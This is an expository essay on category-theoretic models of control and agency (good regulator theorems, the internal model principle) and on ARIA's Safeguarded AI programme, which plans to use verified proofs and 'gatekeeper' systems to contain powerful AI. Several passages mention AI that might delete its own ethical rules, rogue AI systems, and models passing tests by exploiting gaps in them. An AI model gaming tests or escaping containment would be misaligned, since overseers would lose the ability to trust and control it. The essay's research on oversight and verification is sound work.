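Updating and then translating must give the same state as translating and then updating. The other system is a model of the original if the map on states reaches all of X′ and, for each state in X, the map on inputs reaches all of I′. A model is therefore a simpler system whose updates match those of the original.

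The principle concerns an environment, a plant and a controller, and rests on four assumptions:

- Wiring: the environment runs by itself, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
- Regulation: from any starting point, the whole system eventually enters an attracting set, which contains only on-target states, and never leaves it.
- Autonomy: within the attracting set, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
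- Matching: within the attracting set, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

Suppose night and day alternate, and a room loses 1 degree at night and none by day. A heater adds 1 degree when it is on. The room's state is its latest error, which is the heat added minus the heat lost. If the error is 0, the controller switches the heater from on to off or from off to on. It turns the heater off if the room was too warm and on if it was too cold. From any starting point, the heater is on at night and off by day within four steps, and the error stays at 0. From then on the controller just alternates between on and off, so all four assumptions hold.

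Under the first three assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the controller models the whole system within the attracting set. With the matching assumption, the controller also models the environment. In the example, the model maps night to "on" and day to "off".

Baltieri and colleagues then read the model backwards, assigning to each controller state the set of outside states that correspond to it. An observer can treat this set as a belief about which of those outside states is actual. Suppose clear and cloudy nights alternate but lose the same heat. "On" then stands for the belief "a clear night or a cloudy one", and "off" for "the day after a clear night or the day after a cloudy one". Bayesian filtering means revising beliefs about a changing system as observations arrive. The paper proves that the beliefs defined here always change as Bayesian filtering requires, if we work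 with possibilities instead of probabilities. This filtering is very simple, because the observations make no difference and the beliefs for different controller states never overlap. It also uses a less precise version of the environment, in which a clear night may lead to either of the two kinds of day.

Baltieri and colleagues criticise the assumptions they inherited and find the matching assumption hard to justify. Autonomy fails whenever a controller has to keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error. It also fails for the ordinary thermostat described earlier, which kept the room between 18 and 22 degrees. When the heater is off, that thermostat leaves it off at 21 degrees but turns it on at 19, so its next state depends on the room's temperature.

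### The good regulator theorem for embodied agents

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the autonomy and matching assumptions. Their agent is a Moore machine with states X, whose output function r gives an action and whose update function u takes in a sensor value. A function e describes the environment, whose states are Y. It takes an environment state and an action to a new environment state and a sensor value. One step of the coupled system is

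(x, y) ↦ (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x))

An observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y). The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R, called a regulating set, that contains the next state of each of its members. A system that starts in R therefore stays in G forever.

The ordinary thermostat meets this definition when the good set is every state with a temperature from 18 to 22. The six states of its cycle form a regulating set: on at 18 and 20, and off at 19, 20, 21 and 22.

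The rest of the theory concerns what the observer may attribute to the agent. A belief map ψ gives, for each agent state, the set of environment states that the agent considers possible. It is consistent if, for every x and s,

{y′ : e(y, r(x)) = (y′, s) for some y in ψ(x)} ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The new belief must include everything that the old belief, the action and the sensor value leave possible. It may include more, since agents can forget. A normative map φ gives, for each of the agent's states, the environment states that satisfy the agent. The agent is a subjective good regulator if ψ is consistent, ψ(x) is contained in φ(x) for every x, and at least one ψ(x) is non-empty.

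The theorem is that the two definitions agree. Let ψ(x) be the set of all y with (x, y) in R, and φ(x) the set of all y with (x, y) in G. The agent is a good regulator with the sets R and G exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with the maps ψ and φ. The proof matches the conditions one by one. In particular, R contains the next state of each of its members exactly when ψ is consistent.

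For the thermostat, ψ(on) is {18, 20} and ψ(off) is {19, 20, 21, 22}. If the heater is off and the reading is 19, the next temperature must be 18 and the heater turns on. The new belief, "18 or 20", includes 18 but is less precise than the evidence justifies. The theorem does rule out some attributions, such as "off" meaning "exactly 20", because a reading of 20 leads to 19 degrees with the heater still off.

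It rules out few goals, though. The same regulating set works if the good set runs from 10 to 30 degrees. The reversed thermostat, which lets the room cool for ever, is a good regulator if the good set is "below 20". Virgo and colleagues accept this. In their view, the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the way it achieves the goal, and a different observer may choose differently. The theorem also covers only what happens inside the regulating set. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 10 degrees, we cannot tell from the theorem whether the thermostat will recover.

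### The triviality worry

Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop. It has one state, so its "belief" about the environment never changes, however complicated the environment is. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They call the doorstop's model trivial and think most interesting systems lie between the two, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

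Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (*Synthese*, 2024) that theorems like the internal model principle define "model" too permissively to serve their purpose. People cite them as proof that intelligent behaviour requires an internal model, but the definition covers systems that plainly don't use one. Thobani targets a version of the principle by W. M. Wonham, in which the controller must run autonomously and each environment state must have its own controller state.

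One counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring on ground that gradually levels out. The ground's height determines the spring's length, so the spring mirrors the ground and meets both conditions. But it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, and nobody could run it separately to find out what lies ahead.

Requiring the controller to be causally cut off from the environment does not help. Suppose high and low waves alternate hourly on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock far up the beach, and if it is low, the rock ends up on the seabed. No later wave moves the rock, but its radioactive decay acts as a clock. We can sort the rock's states into two groups, one containing "beach, even hour" and "seabed, odd hour", and the other containing the remaining combinations. The rock's state alternates between these groups exactly as the waves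 alternate between high and low, so the rock "models" the sea. The same construction works for any predictable environment and anything that contains a clock and a record of how the environment began.

Thobani argues that a person could not predict waves from the rock because the groups contain infinitely many clock states, which nobody could list. This argument is not convincing for alternating waves, since one only has to check whether the hour is odd, but it is stronger when the pattern is complicated. Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

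The rock is also a model under the definition of Baltieri and colleagues, which doesn't require a model to be useful to anything. Virgo and colleagues in effect accept this permissive definition but make a different claim with it. Their theorem shows that an observer can always describe a good regulator as having a model, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that building a model is necessary.

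### How much the proofs use optics

Matteo Capucci is an author of both 2025 papers, but neither proof uses parametrised optics. Moore machines are lenses, so one could draw the agents as lenses. But the proof of the good regulator theorem is a short chain of equivalences about sets, and its one string diagram only illustrates the coupled system.

Baltieri and colleagues use more category theory. Their maps between systems are charts, which Myers and others use to compare systems. A chart from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) has the parts

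X → Y

X × X′ → Y′

Both parts go forwards, whereas a lens has a part that goes backwards. The result about beliefs uses string diagrams in a Markov category, a setting for reasoning about uncertain processes. These papers are evidence that people can use category theory to reason about agents, but not that the parameter port is the right way to do it.

### Verdicts from agent foundations

Agent-foundations researchers took up the internal model principle because it resembles a theorem they want to prove, that an optimiser must contain a world model. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, was motivated by the hope that small changes to the principle could yield such a proof. The post describes the mathematics as correct and praises the principle for having the controller track how the environment changes, not just its current state.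 *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* explores the same connection.

The post concludes that the internal model principle is not very helpful for this purpose. Under the principle, two accurate clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton model each other, even though hitting one with a hammer has no effect on the other. An agent's world model should change when the world does. The post also calls for a theorem that covers random environments, controllers that act, and the process of getting from bad states to good ones. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post from the same fellowship, points out that the abstract version of the principle puts all the dynamics into one joint rule, so it contains no separate actions.

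The good regulator theorem covers part of this list. Its agents act and can keep using their sensors while they regulate. But the theorem applies only to deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random ones is not straightforward. It has no counterpart to search, and it assumes that the system starts in a state from which regulation succeeds. Baltieri and colleagues require recovery from every starting state, but the model they derive covers only the states the system ends up in.

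Virgo and colleagues suggest removing the observer's choices by considering all the places where one could draw the agent's boundary, all the goals it might have and all the ways it might achieve them. They think category theory would suit the task. The Para construction already describes one small part of that task, redrawing an input as a parameter, but comparing the resulting descriptions would still require some reason to prefer one of them.

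## Institutions, funding and the proposed routes to AI safety

Capucci, who worked on both 2025 papers about regulators, is now an independent researcher. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays him to develop a logic for describing systems, as part of a £59 million programme to make AI safer. The programme is by far the largest source of funding mentioned here, but it is not about optics.

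### Who does the work and who pays

Hedges, Capucci and Gavranović developed categorical cybernetics at Strathclyde. The CyberCat Institute, which works on the subject, began as a network of researchers in 2022 and became a non-profit in 2024, with seed money from 20squares, the company that grew out of the Open Game Engine. The institute plans to turn one or two technologies a year into businesses. Two had reached that stage by 2024: the pricing engine, whose first big client is an airline, and a method in quantum cryptography that attracted venture capital. The institute lists machine learning and economic theory, but not AI safety, as its main interests.

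In *Category Theorists in AI*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) describes where his colleagues have found work. Brendan Fong, who co-wrote the first paper on backpropagation as a functor, runs the Topos Institute, a research institute in Berkeley that focuses on category theory. Sophie Libkind, David Jaz Myers and Owen Lynch won ARIA funding for a proposal on systems theory and moved to the institute's British branch, Topos UK. ARIA also supported the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), a non-profit where Hedges, Neil Ghani and others design programming languages based on category theory.

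Baez tells the story of the company Symbolica as a warning. George Morgan, an engineer at Tesla, doubted that current deep learning could solve every problem, so he left and founded Symbolica to work on symbolic reasoning. The investor Vinod Khosla invested $2 million. Morgan started with hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Then Gavranović, Paul Lessard and several co-authors wrote the position paper *Categorical Deep Learning*. Khosla liked the new direction and invested another $30 million.

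Gavranović and Lessard suggested hiring more category theorists, and Morgan did, including Ghani and Dominic Verity. But he still wanted to pursue hypergraphs, and the disagreements continued. According to Baez, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and had one of them removed from the office, and another resigned. Nondisclosure agreements stop them from talking about it, so Baez's account doesn't include their version or Morgan's. Baez concludes that someone who raises a lot of money with your idea may then be able to fire you.

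### Better concepts of agency

Some researchers hope to make AI safer by first defining agents, goals and control precisely. With good definitions, they could prove which kinds of systems pursue dangerous goals and which accept correction, and engineers could use those proofs to choose designs.

In May 2021 the Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the mathematics of AI safety, brought category theorists and AI safety researchers together online for three weeks. The Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) describes the meeting as a "hammer and nail situation", because category theorists had tools for building abstractions and safety researchers felt they needed some. Spivak proposed focusing less on utility functions and individual agents, and more on how living things and organisations cultivate strategies. Scott Garrabrant presented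 finite factored sets, a way to prove from statistical data that one thing causes another without choosing the variables beforehand.

The Long Term Future Fund paid for the summit, and Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist, described it in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*. He noticed that many conversations went the same way. A safety researcher would say that we want to control AI, and a category theorist would ask whether a thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sided with the category theorists but could see why this was frustrating. In most of the conversations he heard, the category theorists questioned a concept but never went on to offer a tool.

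Hirsh drew an analogy with Russell's paradox, which arose because mathematicians assumed that any description defines a set. They escaped it by giving explicit rules for building sets. Hirsh hoped that structure could similarly replace universal assumptions about truth, intelligence and control, and he proposed a second summit to test the candidates.

The good regulator theorem in the previous section is roughly what he had in mind, since it defines control relative to an observer's choices. It also shows where this route is weakest, because an engineer wants to find out a trained network's goal, and the theorem requires that goal as an input.

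### Specifying a system and checking what an AI built

A different plan doesn't depend on knowing the AI's goals. People write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings, and a specification of what must or must not happen there. An AI that nobody has to trust designs a program or controller and proves that the design meets the specification. A small program checks the proof, and people use only the designs that pass.

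In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (Moby-Dick, 2026), a thread on a category theory forum, the original poster worries that an AI able to rewrite its own code could delete any ethical rules put into it. Baez replies by pointing to ARIA's programme, which he says is not exactly about alignment. Its safety relies on people checking the product rather than on rules inside the AI.

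Some proofs are hard to find but easy to check. For the learner whose error is p², each update with a step size of 0.1 multiplies p by 0.8 and the error by 0.64. A checker can confirm from that factor alone that the error always shrinks, without running the learner. With a step size of 1.1, the factor is 1.44 and the check fails. Engineers call such a decreasing quantity a Lyapunov function. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current plan for ARIA's programme, Nora Ammann expects AI to find these functions for systems where nobody could write one by hand, such as a neural network that controls a power grid.

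Proofs about parts of a system can sometimes be combined into a proof about the whole. In the earlier example of two shops, each shop's discount is half its own discount from the day before plus k times its rival's. If k = 0.4 and neither discount is above 1, each shop can guarantee a discount of at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 the next day, which keeps the other shop's assumption true. If k = 0.6, the guarantee rises to 1.1 and the argument fails. This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers that applies it to Lyapunov functions. The paper partly provides the compositional account of stability that string diagrams alone don't give.

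The weakest parts are the world model and the specification. The thermostat described earlier provably keeps its room between 18 and 22 degrees if the room gains 2 degrees in a step with the heater on and loses 1 with it off. If someone opens a window, the room loses 2 more degrees in every step. Starting from 19 degrees with the heater off, it drops to 16 and stays there even with the heater running. The proof is still correct, but it only covers a room with the window shut. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. The programme therefore also funds research on helping people write and question them, and on monitors that detect when the world stops matching the model.

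### Models of many interacting AI systems

AI systems may also jointly cause harm that none would cause alone, for instance by keeping prices high. If researchers can describe each system and its incentives as a component, they can combine the components into a model of the market, look for bad outcomes, and change the market's rules before those outcomes occur.

Such markets already exist. At the 2021 summit, Kristjan Korjus of Pactum AI described software that negotiates contracts for large firms. It works out what the client values, then makes the other side very different offers that are all worth the same to the client. The CyberCat Institute lists mechanism design, the design of rules for markets and auctions, among the technologies it is developing. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the SAILS team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and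 built mathematical models of those chains. Another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, funds open-source agents that can negotiate with each other and verify the results.

The difficulty here is predicting what the agents will do. We can compose a market correctly without knowing how the firms' algorithms learn, or whether collusion will survive a change of rivals, which in the experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues it often did not. A model that connects the firms correctly but misrepresents how they learn would therefore raise false alarms or miss real problems. The commercial work also serves clients with a different aim, since an airline pays for a pricing engine to increase its own revenue, not to make the market as a whole behave well.

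### Networks that are easier to analyse

The last route is to design neural networks whose architecture guarantees some property whatever their weights are, so nobody has to test for that property after training. Sargsyan's loop-drawing networks are an example. Symbolica was the best-funded attempt to develop this idea.

This approach would make AI safer only if the companies with the most capable models adopted it, and they have little reason to unless the new designs also perform better. The evidence so far comes from small tasks chosen to suit the method. Another limitation is that the guaranteed properties concern the form of a network's output, so a network could have all of them and still pursue a harmful goal.

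David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's programme, proposes a way to avoid the problem of adoption. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which is useful inside a properly engineered vessel. In his proposal, the large network stays contained and is still opaque, but it helps build small networks that each do one job and that people check.

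### ARIA's original plan

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024. Its first goal was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, calls it a mathematical box for a powerful genie. He quotes Dalrymple as saying it was for a period when AI systems would be too powerful to release on the internet, or even to let people talk to freely, but not so clever that nobody could contain them.

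The plan also had a political aim. By showing that contained AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials, ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

One part of the programme would develop the theory and tools, another the machine learning, and a third the applications. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, and in August 2026 it listed 15 as active and seven as closed.

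| Lead | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | models that experts, officials and software can build together and verify | active |
| Matteo Capucci, independent | a logic that relates different specification languages | active |
| Filippo Bonchi, University of Pisa | distances between systems, to bound the behaviour of black boxes | active |
| Sam Staton, University of Oxford | bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour | active |
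| Ohad Kammar, University of Edinburgh | a common language for random processes | closed |
| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, GLAIVE | a programming language that can express category theory directly | closed |

The theory teams were to jointly produce one dissertation-length document that defined the languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write world models, specifications and proofs.

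### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single organisation to do the machine-learning part, and asked for applications by 1 October 2025, but then cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, supported this impression. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy.

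He hadn't realised they could stop so close to the deadline. But when he told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

Dalrymple instead wanted to add more to the toolkit and use it on software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical systems. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI lets more people carry out skilled attacks.

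ARIA presented the change as a broadening, but *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post by Baez on Azimuth, describes it as a narrowing for most of the category theorists. Many teams had been designing formalisms, and Myers was supposed to integrate them all, which Baez thought would be a huge job. After the change, all but a few teams were cut off from the main project and could do whatever they wanted. The remaining work was a "categorical core" of software for programming with categorical concepts, the double operadic theory of systems, and some example applications, including one with Petri nets.

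Baez was an outside observer and apologised in advance for errors. Still, the two accounts are compatible, since a toolkit can serve more uses with fewer formalisms. Fifteen theory projects were still active the following August, so the teams had probably kept their grants but lost their place in the plan.

### A new director and a second thesis

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. It said AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. If people can get the same model without a gatekeeper, the gatekeeper offers little protection.

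ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) announced in April that Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann after almost three years, the usual term for a director. Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser. According to the notes to his Cognitive Revolution interview, released in July, he no longer believes that the world will coordinate to ensure that everyone uses AI safely, and he blames China's drive to make its own advanced chips. He now expects both rogue and well-intentioned AI systems, and hopes that the good ones will use formal proofs to establish trust and defend themselves together.

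In her programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann also gives up the political goal, because she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient by protecting the systems it depends on. The £18 million funds the toolkit.

The thesis calls "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" its bet for the theory. Engineers describe systems with differential equations, Petri nets, circuits, Markov processes and many other formalisms, and Ammann wants one underlying language that can express and combine them all. Her most ambitious comparison is with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL. The planned software would store models and proofs as structured objects instead of text, require a proof for some changes, and let many AI agents work on their own copies at once.

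Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme, as evidence that verification works in practice. In HACMS, verified software that included the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA now offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified security software, and has sought another team to attack that software. As of November 2026, ARIA had not announced the first-round winners. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

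The long theoretical document is late. Baez reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write about 300 pages by September 2026, and the notes to Dalrymple's interview gave the same month. In late September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the document as an "intended output", and there was no sign of a published version by early December.

### How much of this is categorical cybernetics

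Very little of Safeguarded AI depends on parametrised optics. Ammann's thesis mentions neither optics nor lenses. In the slides *Category-theoretic systems theory*, Corfield (2025), a philosopher whom ARIA funds, puts the double operadic theory of systems at the centre of the programme's approach. Libkind and Myers use lenses in that theory to carry signals between state machines, not to pass gradients or payoffs back to a parameter.

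The Safeguarded AI programme and categorical cybernetics share people more than mathematics. In a comment on Baez's post about the meeting, Capucci describes his colleagues' part of the programme as a toolkit for compositional modelling and verification. He says that much of it combines existing work, such as model checking, probabilistic languages and Baez's own work on open systems, and that what is new is mostly doing all of them at once. If the toolkit succeeds, it will be good evidence for categorical systems theory but only weak evidence that learners, players and controllers are all parametrised optics, because the plan would be almost unchanged without that idea.

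The markets route is arguably the clearest use of categorical cybernetics in the strict sense, because it uses open games. The architecture route uses the Para construction, usually without a backward pass.

### Is the work too slow?

The strongest evidence for this objection comes from ARIA itself. AI progress overtook the programme's machine-learning plan in about a year and a half, before the main award had been made. It then overtook the programme's assumption about who would have access to dangerous models. The theory is late, and the tools may not be usable until the end of 2027.

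Ammann replies that fast AI is both a reason for the work and a means of doing it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody can review code by hand at that rate. Formal proof used to be too laborious for large systems, but the same models can now write the proofs, and a proof checker can verify them whether or not the models are trustworthy.

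This is a good argument for verification but a weaker one for new categorical foundations, because AI systems can also write proofs in existing languages such as Lean, which are probably enough to verify a firewall. A common language for models should matter most in applications that mix software, physics and chance, such as energy grids, but ARIA has postponed those.

### Do papers in category theory change what developers build?

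*How theory can help AI safety*, an essay by researchers in agent foundations, concedes that it is very hard to see how category theory papers would change what programmers at OpenAI type, but argues that theory often helps less directly. Einstein's E = mc² showed that matter contains enormous energy before anyone knew how to release it. Chaos theory gives forecasters good reason not to try predicting the weather a month ahead. The researchers hope for similar results about AI, for example that a certain way of training has some chance of producing systems that accept correction.

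These examples all show that something is possible or impossible. The definition of a parametrised optic shows neither, since it applies to a stream as well as to a learner. Sargsyan's theorem about softmax attention comes closer because it rules something out, but nobody has yet connected it to a danger from AI.

Dalrymple's more direct answer is to give AI companies the hard new problems they need for training their models. Proofs are much harder to cheat on than tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while a model can pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps in them. ARIA will release its toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple expects companies to train on it and produce models that are better at proving software correct.

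Those models would also be better at reasoning in general, which is a version of the worry that keeps Baez out of the programme. He is glad that ARIA pays category theorists to work on safety and not on raw capability, but he points out that they could also stay away from AI. Capucci answers that people can always find bad uses for mathematics this abstract, and that retreating to an ivory tower would waste what society has given its mathematicians. He would rather encourage good uses, such as balancing electricity grids, and be politically active. Baez has found that staying away gives him limited control over how his work is used. He chose to work on software for modelling epidemics, but his mathematics for open systems helped to inspire the theory at the centre of ARIA's programme.
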